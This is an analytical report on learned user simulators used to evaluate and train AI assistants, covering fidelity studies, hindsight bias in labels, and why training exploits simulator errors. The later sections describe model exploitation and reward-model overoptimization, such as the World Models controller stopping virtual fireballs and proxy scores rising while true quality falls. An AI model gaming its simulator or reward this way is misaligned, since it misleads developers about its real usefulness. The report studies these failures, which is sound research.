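*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison between simulators and people. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail customer service and a language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer instead, covering all 165 tasks three times, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. Only four of the simulators are fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behavior. The others are general models with a role-playing prompt, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about learned simulators.

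The team's User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100. Four cover behavior: communication style, how the customer gives out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth covers how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people, and the sixth how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's. For each behavior, with $M$ for the simulator's rate and $H$ for the human one, the score is

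$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives an index of about 48. Comparing groups of human participants with one another gave an index of 92.7. The best simulator, a prompted DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0.

Much of the gap arises because simulators are easier customers than people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the human customer twice wrote "Wrong reservation". In the same task, GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right booking, but also told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its plan or made an alternative request in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

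The evidence for weak pushback is more limited than the examples suggest. The error-reaction score counts emotional words, accusations and changes of plan in all of the customer's turns, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and they chose the examples to illustrate the pattern. Some prompted simulators also score well on this component. GPT-5.1 scores 88.1, compared with 93.5 for people.

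The four fine-tuned simulators scored poorly overall, with indices from 46.9 to 67.2. UserLM-8b scored 62.0. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of its turns, compared with 1.0% for people, and gave nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. UserLM-8b was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, but here it played an airline passenger with a detailed brief, talking to an agent that looks up bookings. Because the assistant, the task and the instructions were all new, the experiment can't isolate which of them caused the poor results.

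A simulator that makes the assistant fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. Naous and colleagues called their lower success rate with UserLM-8b more realistic, but they had no human success rate to compare it with. Here, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with prompted simulators, so prompted customers tend to make the job too easy. With all four fine-tuned simulators, it succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, which seems right for a simulated customer that acts like an employee.

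Newer learned simulators may do better. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench. With every purpose-built simulator, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure of 63.6%. With prompted frontier models it was between 82.4% and 84.4%, and with two small models without simulator training it was about 15 points below the human figure. But that human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, some of these gaps reflect the change of agent, and people might well have succeeded more often with the newer one.

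Prompting a simulator to be more realistic backfired in a small trial. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but also twice as hesitant as people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### The same simulator in different settings

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators, two of them learned, with real WildChat users on coding and writing tasks. A language model described each user's behavior under six headings, such as how they made requests and how they responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters. They then compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster, using the Jensen–Shannon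 divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies match.

On coding, two groups of real users differed by 0.028. The closest simulator, a prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, and a learned simulator called HumanLM-opinion differed by 0.247. On writing, groups of real users differed by 0.020, while the closest simulator, UserLM-8b, differed from real users by 0.411. This score probably overstates UserLM-8b's similarity to real users, because its training data overlap with the test conversations. Gemini's simulated programmers were too friendly and grateful, and lacked the terse, businesslike manner of many real programmers.

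The real users in WildChat talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, a much newer model. Real people would presumably behave somewhat differently with Qwen3.5, so even a perfect simulator would show a gap, and the benchmark would count its correct adaptation as an error. The baseline of 0.028 doesn't correct for this, because both groups of people in it used the old assistants. The difference in assistants accounts for an unknown share of the measured gap, but it can't explain the differences between simulators, which all talked to Qwen3.5.

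HumanLM-opinion also scored 46.9 on τ-bench, the lowest of the four fine-tuned models there. So it was about as close to real users as the best prompted model in coding chats, but much worse than most prompted models in customer service. The two studies measure different things, but one good benchmark result is not enough to show that a simulator will be faithful in other settings.

A simulator's accuracy can change when only the assistant's style changes. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) tested one simulator on the same tasks with several versions of an assistant. The simulator completed 62.8% of the workflows correctly when the assistant replied only that an attempt had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. In one task, the simulated user had to try up to five car models in turn to get a taxi. With the less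 informative assistant, it gave up after three and moved on to booking a restaurant. With the other, the conversation contained a list of the models already tried, and the simulator went on to the fourth, which worked.

Real users would probably also lose track more often with a terse assistant, so part of that 30-point drop may be realistic. But people remember, or write down, which cars they have asked for. If training made an assistant more concise, this simulator would start failing tasks for a reason that has little to do with how real users behave, and the reward would push the assistant back towards repeating itself.

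### Why held-out perplexity misses this

Developers usually check a learned simulator by its perplexity on held-out logs, which are conversations not used for fitting. Like the one-step error, perplexity depends on which assistant's conversations supply the histories. Holding out some users, as Naous and colleagues did, guards against memorising individual people, but those users still talked to the data-collecting assistant. A larger held-out set would make the perplexity estimate more precise, but it would not measure how well the simulator predicts users talking to a different assistant.

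The earlier example of the assistant that asks five questions in a row shows how little a serious fault can raise a simulator's perplexity on logged conversations. Only 0.032% of the logged conversations of that length contained the five questions. Suppose that the simulator's loss is 10 nats per token on the user's answer to the fifth question and about 2 elsewhere, which is UserLM-8b's average. Perplexity over all the logged messages at that point in a conversation would rise from 7.42 to 7.44, too little for anyone to notice. With the new assistant, the fault would appear in a third of conversations of that length.

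Logs from other assistants make a better test, and the PRISM conversations that Naous and colleagues used include a wider range of models than WildChat. But perplexity on any logs doesn't measure exposure bias, because every prediction starts from a real history. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, therefore tests separately whether the simulator makes the same next decision as a real shopper from the same recorded state, and whether it behaves realistically over a whole session when it runs freely. A simulator that does well on the first test won't necessarily do well on the second.

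Even a loss measured on the right histories might not predict how useful a simulator is. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning call this problem objective mismatch. The model is trained to predict accurately, but the controller that uses it needs to make good decisions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared the likelihood that learned models gave to recorded next states with the reward a controller earned by planning with each model. It covered 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a running robot. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on recordings of expert control, but there was no clear relationship on data spread over the whole range of states.

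In another experiment, the researchers started with a cart-pole model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They adjusted the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller perform as badly as possible without lowering the validation likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. A good validation likelihood therefore doesn't rule out a model that leads to poor control, though this adversarial search doesn't show how often ordinary fitting produces one.

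In another experiment in the same paper, which resembles the logging problem, a cart-pole model fitted only to data from the controller's own runs kept improving on held-out data of that kind, while its error on the wider range of states quickly grew. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of follow-up work, reports that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the resulting actions. All of this work concerns physical control, and nobody has run the thousand-model experiment with user simulators, but the reasoning carries over easily enough. A simulator's perplexity improves when it correctly predicts "pls" instead of "please", and worsens very little when it misses the rare message in which a user gives up.

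More detailed scores also miss some faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the τ-bench one, planted ten faults in a simulator, such as a changed goal, a missing constraint or early stopping, and checked whether three published evaluation suites gave the faulty versions lower scores. The suites caught six, five and six of the ten. None detected a simulated user instructed to favor one agent, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work than for unaltered ones. The team's own suite caught all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

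Their paper also explains that this is hard to fix with logs alone because a recorded session contains only the user's reply to what the old agent did. If a new agent does something else, the recording doesn't show what the right reply would be, and the only way to find out is to ask people.

### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have repeatedly compared a learned simulator with real people while an assistant was in training. Such a study would save the assistant at several stages, have both people and the simulator talk to each saved version, and check whether the difference between them grows. ConvApparel has people and simulators with two assistants, but neither assistant is a later stage of the other. Phan and colleagues measured their simulator's fidelity on several benchmarks, then froze it and trained an agent against it without comparing it with people again. Suh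 and colleagues tested their finished assistants with people and with unfamiliar simulators, but those tests measured the assistants rather than the learned simulator. We don't know whether the simulator's fidelity drops in the first 50 of their roughly 300 training steps, near the end, or hardly at all.

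## Can a simulator that fits its data still be wrong for a new assistant?

In principle, training a learned simulator on enough varied conversations would remove the errors caused by sparse data. Some simulators also have a fault that comes from how developers tell them what sort of user to play, and more data from the same assistant can't fix it.

To test an assistant on flight bookings or angry customers, a developer needs a way to steer the simulator. Developers usually label each recorded conversation with a goal, a persona or a trait such as "easily frustrated", then fine-tune the simulator to predict the user's messages given the label. A language model normally writes the label after reading the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) proves that such a label can carry information about what the old assistant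 did later in the conversation, and calls the resulting error look-ahead bias.

Suppose a customer gets three useless answers in a row and loses her temper. An annotator reads the transcript and writes "easily frustrated", although the customer may be a patient person. A simulator given that label will write angry replies even to an assistant that solves the problem straight away.

### A label written with hindsight

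Let $z$ be the label, and let $q(z \mid \cdot)$ be its probability given part of a conversation with the data-collecting assistant. With unlimited data and no fitting error, the simulator learns exactly how people with label $z$ wrote in the logs. By Bayes' rule, that is

$$\hat P(u_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z) = P(u_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\,\frac{q(z \mid h_{t+1})}{q(z \mid h_t, a_t)}.$$

So the simulator follows real users' behavior, tilted towards messages that made the label more likely. To run it, a developer draws a label as often as it occurs in the logs and lets the simulator talk to an assistant $\pi$. Multiplying the turns together gives Theorem 1, for a whole conversation $\tau$ of $T$ turns:

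$$\frac{\hat p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\pi(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim L(z \mid \tau)}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{q(z \mid h_t)}{q(z \mid h_t, a_t)}\right],$$

where $L(z \mid \tau)$ is the probability that the annotator gives the finished conversation the label $z$. Each factor compares the label's probability just before one of the assistant's replies with its probability just after. If no reply ever changes that probability, every factor is 1 and the simulated conversations have the right frequencies. Otherwise, they generally don't. The new assistant appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so the distortion of a given conversation is the same whichever assistant is being tested, even the old one.

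The paper's example is a shopper who makes a vague request and gets one recommendation. Shoppers buy item 1 80% of the time when it is recommended, and item 0 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half the logged conversations ended in a purchase. Each conversation has a label recording whether the shopper bought the item. If a new assistant always recommends item 1, real shoppers would buy 80% of the time, but the simulated rate stays at 50% because half the labels are "purchase" and a simulated shopper follows the label whatever the assistant recommends. Theorem 1 gives the same result, since the factor for a purchase of item 1 is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and 0.625 × 80% is 50%.

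An assistant that always recommended item 0 would get 50% too. Tennenholtz and colleagues write about evaluating assistants, not training them, but an assistant trained in this simulator with purchases as the reward would get no more reward for recommending the better item.

This simulator would look excellent on held-out logs, even though using the label makes it a bad simulation of shoppers. Given the label, it predicts every shopper's decision with certainty, for a loss of zero. Without the label, no simulator could get below 0.50 nats on that decision, because real shoppers are unpredictable.

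There is some evidence of the bias in ordinary chat. Tennenholtz and colleagues fine-tuned simulators on WildChat with different kinds of labels and had them talk to a model that imitated the logged assistant. Real conversations averaged 4.31 turns. Simulated ones averaged 5.19 when the label was a profile of the user's traits, 6.01 when it was a persona and goal, and 7.37 when it described the whole scenario. We would expect this order from the theorem, because the scenario label contains the most hindsight, with fields for how the request evolved and for the old assistant's role and style.

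Simulators with scenario labels also gave too much detail. They wrote "highly detailed" requests in 24.5% of conversations, compared with 11.5% for people. In one shopping example, a real shopper opened by asking for fashionable winter boots and mentioned their height only after the agent had shown some over-the-knee pairs. The simulated shopper's first message asked for black, waterproof, mid-calf boots under $150.

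Not every discrepancy comes from the label. People refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of WildChat conversations, compared with 28.7% for the simulator with scenario labels and 32.3% for one without labels. Because the rate was also low without labels, look-ahead bias can't explain most of the shortfall.

### When a label changes its meaning

Even if an evaluator wants only frustrated users, and so doesn't care how often the label occurs, the simulator still reproduces the people who were frustrated with the old assistant. If that assistant was poor, they were mostly ordinary people, whereas users who get frustrated with a good assistant are probably more impatient or have harder requests.

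Theorem 2 measures this mismatch with a density ratio. At each turn, take the probability of the user's message among real people who would get label $z$ with the new assistant, and divide it by the simulator's probability. Call this $\rho_t$, and multiply it over the turns to get $W_T$. A perfect match gives $W_T = 1$ for every conversation. If the variance of $\rho_t$ is at least some $\eta > 0$ at every turn and history, then

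$$\operatorname{Var}(W_T) \ge (1+\eta)^T - 1.$$

Tennenholtz and colleagues call this geometric growth "controllability collapse". They illustrate $\eta$ with two equally common requests, A and B. With the old assistant, every A succeeds and half the Bs do, so two thirds of successful conversations start with A. With a stricter new assistant, half the As and a tenth of the Bs succeed, so five sixths of successful conversations start with A. A simulator given the label "success" still opens with A two thirds of the time. The ratio of the new share to the old is 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.125. If every turn contributed that much, the variance of $W_T$ would be at least 0.80 after 5 turns and 9.5 after 20.

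This variance matters most to someone who tries to correct the simulation by weighting each conversation by $W_T$. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 simulated conversations with a weight variance of 9.5 give about as precise an estimate as 95 correctly distributed ones. Averaging the simulated scores without weights avoids this problem, because the variance of a score between 0 and 10 can't explode, but the average can still be wrong. The paper's abstract describes the variance of "evaluation metrics" as exploding, without distinguishing these two cases.

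The assumption about $\eta$ is also stronger than Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a new policy guarantees $\eta > 0$, but their own recommender example is a counterexample. Every shopper in it opens with the same request, and a shopper labeled "purchase" buys with either assistant, so $\rho_t$ is always 1 and the variance is zero. The simulated success rate is still 30 points too low. Even when the ratio varies early on, it may stop varying once the label is settled, for instance after the user has bought something. Geometric growth requires a new mismatch at every turn, and whether real conversations have one is an empirical question.

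### Four unfamiliar shop assistants

To find out, the team extended the ConvApparel shopping data to 13 shoe-selling agents, fine-tuned simulators on people's conversations with nine of them, and tested the simulators on the other four. Of these four, the Domain Expert lectures on materials and biomechanics, the Empathetic Listener validates the shopper's feelings, and the Enthusiastic Rambler digresses into anecdotes. The Efficient Matchmaker is limited to 40 words and instructed not to say hello. The team compared the simulators with 1,267 conversations that people had with these four agents.

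The "standard" simulator in the table takes as input a label based on the whole conversation, but no information about the agent. The other versions replace the label with a user state that changes every turn, add the agent's instructions to the input, or do both.

| Simulator | Words per turn with the Matchmaker | Variance ratio, 2 turns | Variance ratio, 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 11.7 | 1 | 1 |
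| Standard | 25.4 | 1.76 | 7.19 |
| Standard, with agent's instructions | 13.2 | 1.28 | 2.14 |
| Turn-by-turn state | 14.1 | 1.14 | 1.44 |
| Turn-by-turn state, with agent's instructions | 11.8 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

People wrote about the same amount to all four agents, between 11.3 and 12.4 words per turn, but the standard simulator wrote 8.6 words per turn to the Rambler and 25.4 to the Matchmaker. With the Matchmaker, it also expressed negative sentiment in 26.8% of conversations, compared with 11.9% for people, and refined its request step by step in 8.8%, compared with 41.3% for people.

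The variance ratio is the variance of the user's total word count in simulated conversations divided by the variance in real ones. It's a proxy, as the paper acknowledges, because Theorem 2 is about density ratios, not word counts. Some of the excess variance also comes from pooling the four agents. The standard simulator's average total was 28 words with the Domain Expert and 92 with the Matchmaker, and that gap adds to the pooled variance. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the standard simulator is 0.34 to 3.00 at two turns, which is compatible with no excess, and 1.18 to 16.27 at six or more. For the best version, the interval at six or more turns is 0.93 to 1.57.

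A more direct test used two classifiers to estimate the label's probability from unfinished conversations. One was trained on people's conversations with the training agents and the other on their conversations with the unseen agents. Together they give an estimate of $\rho_t$. For the standard simulator, the variance of the cumulative ratio rose from 0.24 at two turns to 5.14 at five. For the best version, it was 0.05 at five turns. When the test was repeated with simulators built on Qwen3, an open-weight model from another company, the corresponding variances were 3.81 and 0.11. This looks like the predicted growth, but the versions aren't directly comparable, because the ratio for the turn-by-turn simulators is computed against their changing states instead of a label for the whole conversation.

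I trust the direction of these results more than their size. The simulators talked to a fine-tuned Gemini model imitating the agents that people had talked to, so some of the differences may come from the imitation. The tests on unseen agents also don't include a simulator with no label, so it's hard to say how much of the standard simulator's problems come from hindsight and how much from unfamiliarity with the agents. Finally, the agents differed because they had different written instructions. None had been trained against the simulator, and that training could produce quite different behavior.

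### Removing the hindsight

One remedy is to use only labels that are fixed before the conversation starts, such as the user's age, occupation or stated purpose. The assistant's replies can't affect them, so every factor in Theorem 1 is 1. However, public chat logs don't include this information, so somebody has to collect it in advance, and the evaluator can no longer specify a particular outcome. The paper's own version doesn't quite meet the condition, because its annotator infers the user's traits from the whole conversation. These traits can include an "adversarial" tone, which the old assistant may have provoked. The simulator also followed these profiles loosely. A judge model scored the match at 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the real conversations that the profiles came from.

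Another remedy is the turn-by-turn state, a short note on the user's mood, mental effort and immediate aim that the simulator writes before each message. The annotator who prepares the training notes sees the conversation only up to that point, so later replies can't influence them. This method gives up control over where the conversation ends. To recover some of it, Tennenholtz and colleagues add a starting mood and a rule for how the mood reacts to the assistant, both fixed in advance. With a "low-patience" rule, 38.6% of simulated shoppers became frustrated with the Domain Expert and 9.8% with the Empathetic Listener. With the label "ends frustrated", between 75% and 78% became frustrated with every agent, which makes a good agent indistinguishable from a bad one. The study had no group of impatient people to check the 38.6% against.

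The notes are also guesses about feelings. Compared with the emotions shoppers reported, the simulator's states had an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 would mean no missed or false detections. But errors in the notes seem to do limited damage. When the team randomly changed 30% of the training states, the variance ratio at five turns rose from 1.02 to 1.26, far below the standard simulator's 4.89.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) has already used a simulator with turn-by-turn states to train an assistant. With an external judge supplying the reward, that assistant met 41.1% of the requirements on a benchmark's checklists, compared with 40.6% for an assistant trained against an ordinary fine-tuned simulator. Results varied by up to a percentage point between sampling runs, so there was no clear benefit. The experiment wasn't designed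 to detect whether the simulator behaved better with an unfamiliar assistant, and both simulators received goals summarized from recorded conversations.

The remaining remedy keeps the whole-conversation label and adds the assistant's instructions to the simulator's input. Real users never see those instructions, but the simulator can use them to interpret the label, because "frustrated" implies a different kind of person when the assistant is rude than when it is kind. To learn this, the simulator needs people's conversations with many different assistants, and most developers have logs from only a few. It also has to generalise to instructions that were not in its training data.

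Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it changes the assistant's weights but not its system prompt, so the simulator would receive the same description at step 300 as at step 1. For assistants with hidden instructions, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest a short "policy card" that summarises the assistant's observed behavior. A developer could presumably update the card periodically during training, but the paper doesn't test that.

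### Does a summarised goal have the same fault?

The simulators in assistant training mostly receive a short goal, not a judgment of how the conversation went. Theorem 1 suggests testing such a goal by asking whether the annotator would have written something different if the assistant had replied differently.

The goal "convert a website into a PDF" passes easily. The user has probably stated this goal in the opening message, and no later reply will change it, so the factors in the theorem are all close to 1. "Get a script for converting a website, find that it fails, and settle for printing the page" does not pass, because it depends on the old assistant having written a bad script.

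The goals for UserLM-8b should be relatively safe. GPT-4o read the whole conversation but was told to leave out specific details. In one example from its prompt, a request for five beautiful sights in Algeria becomes a wish for recommendations on what to see there. In another, less clear-cut example, the user asks whether a particular allergy medicine causes weight gain, reads the answer, and then asks the same about antihistamines in general. A summary that covers both questions gives the simulator the second one before the assistant has answered the first.

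Perplexity can't show how much a simulator relies on information leaked from later in the conversation. When Naous and colleagues gave UserLM-8b the user's goal, its perplexity on the PRISM conversations fell from 14.92 to 7.42. Much of that improvement is legitimate, because a real user has a goal from the start, but leaked information would lower perplexity in the same way. The experiments by Tennenholtz and colleagues don't settle the question either, because their persona-and-goal label contains far more hindsight than a one-line goal. It also lists the user's requirements, how the user corrects mistakes, and what the assistant does to annoy them.

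The example of the tenant with the broken boiler shows the effect a mild leak could have. Suppose one in five of the old assistant's drafts suggested a rent reduction, and 30% of tenants who saw the suggestion took it up, while 5% of those who didn't see it thought of it themselves. Then 10% of the summaries would read "get a letter asking for a rent reduction". Among real tenants, the share asking for a reduction would rise to 30% with a new assistant that always suggested it and fall to 5% with one that never did. In the simulator, the share would stay at 10% with either assistant, so the new assistant would get no credit for making a useful suggestion.

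The leak could also make the assistant that asks three questions before writing look more productive than it is. Its last question is whether the tenant wants a repair or a rent reduction. Some real tenants decided only after seeing a draft, but a simulated tenant can answer at once because its goal already includes the decision.

A developer could check for hindsight in a simulator's goals by writing each goal twice, once from the whole conversation and once from the opening message alone, and comparing how the two simulators respond to an unfamiliar assistant. The second version can't contain hindsight, but it will also contain little information when the opening message is as vague as "hi, can you help me with something".

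## Why does training find the simulator's errors?

Training compares replies by their simulated scores and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. A reply can score well because it is good or because the simulator is wrong about how people would react to it. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so training reinforces both kinds of reply. The simulator's errors would matter less if the assistant met them only by chance, because some would raise its score, others would lower it, and many would cancel out over 100,000 conversations. Gaining simulated reward through errors in the learned model, without gaining real reward, is called model exploitation.

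### Choosing from 100 strategies

Suppose an assistant can choose among 100 strategies for replying, and real people would like them all equally. The logs contain many examples of each of 90 strategies. For these, the simulated score differs from the true value by a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 10 are unfamiliar, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. All the errors are independent and normally distributed.

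The simulator is right on average about both groups, so a strategy picked at random has an expected error of zero. It also has a 10% chance of being unfamiliar. Picking the strategy with the highest simulated score instead favors strategies whose scores are too high. The largest of 90 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.47, so the best familiar score exceeds the truth by about 0.5 × 2.47 = 1.2. The largest of 10 draws averages only 1.54, but errors on unfamiliar strategies are typically six times as large, so the best unfamiliar score exceeds the truth by about 3 × 1.54 = 4.6. The strategy with the highest score overall is unfamiliar about 98% of the time.

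So far the mistake costs nothing, because all the strategies are equally good. Now let their true values vary too, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. Measure true values and scores from the average, so that 0 is an ordinary strategy. If the true value $v$ and the error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$, then a strategy with simulated score $s$ has an expected true value of

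$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\; s.$$

For a familiar strategy the fraction is 1/1.25, so 80% of a high score's lead over the average is real. For an unfamiliar one it is 1/10. The best familiar score is now about 2.8 points above average, of which 2.2 are real. The best unfamiliar score is 4.9 points above average, of which only 0.5 is real. Choosing the highest-scoring of all 100 strategies brings a real improvement of about 0.75 on average, compared with 2.2 when choosing from only the 90 familiar ones. Including the ten unfamiliar strategies makes the outcome much worse, even though they are as good on average as the others.

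Pushing for a higher score can also lower the real value. Among all 100 strategies, one that scores 2.5 points above average is typically 1.5 points better in reality, because most strategies with that score are familiar. One that scores 5 points above average is almost certainly unfamiliar and is typically only 0.5 points better in reality.

This result depends partly on the errors being independent. If the simulator misjudged all ten unfamiliar strategies by the same amount, there would be one large error for training to find instead of ten. In the version where all strategies are equally good, an unfamiliar strategy would then win only about a third of the time, and the winning score would exceed the truth by 1.9 on average instead of 4.6. A language model's errors are probably somewhere between independent and identical, since a simulator that answers one odd question too neatly is likely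 to do the same with others.

### From one choice to a training run

Reinforcement learning changes the assistant in thousands of small steps, and their effects can compound. Suppose the assistant has a habit that appears in 1% of its conversations, and simulated users react to it more favorably than real people would. If each training step raises the odds of the habit by 5%, it appears in 10% of conversations after 50 steps, 57% after 100 and 99% after 200. The simulator's weights haven't changed, but it now predicts users' reactions badly in nearly every conversation.

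Gao and colleagues measured how far reinforcement learning moves a model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The divergence rose throughout training, and without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Each step starts from where the last one ended. They contrast this with best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from the model. That method searches close to the original model, and its divergence grows only with about the logarithm of $n$.

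Errors in the opposite direction become rarer during training. If the simulated tenant with the broken boiler reacts badly to a useful question, the assistant asks it less often, and the error soon stops appearing in rollouts. Errors in the assistant's favor become more common. A developer who samples conversations late in training will therefore find mostly errors in the assistant's favor, even if the simulator was equally likely to err either way at the start.

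There is a limit on how much selection can gain from errors, and it comes from a recent paper about rewards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a starting policy that chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, which are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a policy at an average divergence of at most $K$ from it can gain at most

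$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

The proof also applies to quantities other than rewards. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the simulator's errors, the same inequality limits how far the simulated score can exceed the true score. In the example, going from a random choice among the 90 familiar strategies to a single one takes a divergence of $\log 90 = 4.5$ nats, which limits the excess to 1.5. The actual excess was 1.2. For the 10 unfamiliar strategies, the limit is 6.4 and the actual excess was 4.6.

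Because $K$ is under a square root, halving the simulator's errors lowers the ceiling as much as cutting the divergence to a quarter. This favors improving the simulator over training less, provided the simulator also improves on the unfamiliar strategies.

### Model bias in PILCO

Robotics researchers met a related problem earlier, when they tried to limit wear on robots by having them learn mostly inside a model of their own motion. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) explained in *PILCO* why such methods often failed when the robot had to learn from scratch. A small set of recorded movements fits many different models, and a method that picks one and treats it as correct suffers from what they call model bias. Once a predicted movement leaves the recorded range, the predictions are "essentially arbitrary, but they are claimed with full confidence".

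PILCO uses a Gaussian process instead, which gives a probability distribution over all the models that fit the data. Its predictions become less certain farther from the recordings, and the controller takes that uncertainty into account. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a real cart after 17.5 seconds of experience.

*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) reports a later test on a simulated version of the task that kept only the model's average prediction and removed its uncertainty. This made the model overconfident, and learning success fell from 94.52% to 0%, even though the method records new data after every round of learning.

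This result shows how harmful misplaced confidence can be, but the controller wasn't exploiting a false prediction of success. Deisenroth and colleagues attribute the failure to arbitrary predicted movements that came nowhere near the target, so that changing the controller made no difference to the predicted score.

A language model has a version of PILCO's problem, even though it outputs probabilities. When a learned simulator assigns a 60% probability to "just write it", that number reflects how much users vary, not how reliable the model is for this kind of user. Developers can roughly estimate that reliability by training several models separately, called an ensemble, and treating disagreement among them as a warning.

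### A game learned from recordings

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter game Doom. The player dodges fireballs that monsters throw from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

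In "World Models" (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy and used them to train a neural network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this virtual game and tested it in the real one.

In some games in early experiments, the controller moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all. In others, a fireball began to form and the controller's movements made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that a policy like this usually visits states that the model gets wrong because those states are far from its training data. The controller could also read the network's hidden state, which they compare to having access to a game engine's memory. An assistant in a rollout normally sees only the simulator's messages,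 so it lacks this advantage.

The network's sampling temperature controls how random the virtual game is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and compared their scores. The figures after ± show how much scores varied from game to game.

| Temperature | Score in the virtual game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
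| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived nearly the full minute in the virtual game and did slightly worse than random play in the real one. At 0.10, though, the monsters never fire no matter what the controller does. Any controller can get a nearly perfect score there without learning or exploiting anything, so the gap of almost 1,900 points in that row is mostly due to the broken simulator.

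At a randomness setting of 1.15, the controller instead does better in the real game than in the virtual one. The best result on the public leaderboard at the time was 820. The extra randomness made tricks unreliable without making the model more accurate. A movement that stops a fireball only when the network responds in one particular way will often fail when its responses vary. At 1.30, the randomness made the virtual game too hard to learn from, and the score in the real game fell again.

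A developer who had only the virtual scores would have chosen the controller trained at temperature 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber knew that 1.15 was best only because they could test the controllers in the real game. The equivalent for an assistant is a trial with people at every temperature setting. Raising the temperature of a user simulator also makes its messages less coherent as well as less predictable, a side effect that doesn't occur with the game's fireballs.

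### When a higher score helps nobody

In conversation, simulated reward can rise without any benefit to people because the judge overrates what it reads, because the simulator reacts as no person would, or because the assistant takes advantage of a weakness that real people share. Only the second case counts as model exploitation in this report. The three cases also have different remedies.

Overrating by the judge is the best measured of these problems. People are expensive to ask, so Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model stand in for them. It labeled pairs of answers, the team fitted smaller proxy reward models to the labels, and then trained language models to maximize the proxy's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement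 learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. More data and larger proxies gave better gold scores.

As Gao and colleagues point out, the formula for independent normal errors can't account for this fall, because it predicts that the true reward rises with the score, only more slowly. Errors that are larger for unfamiliar answers can cause the fall, as they did with the 100 strategies, but other mechanisms may have been involved in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

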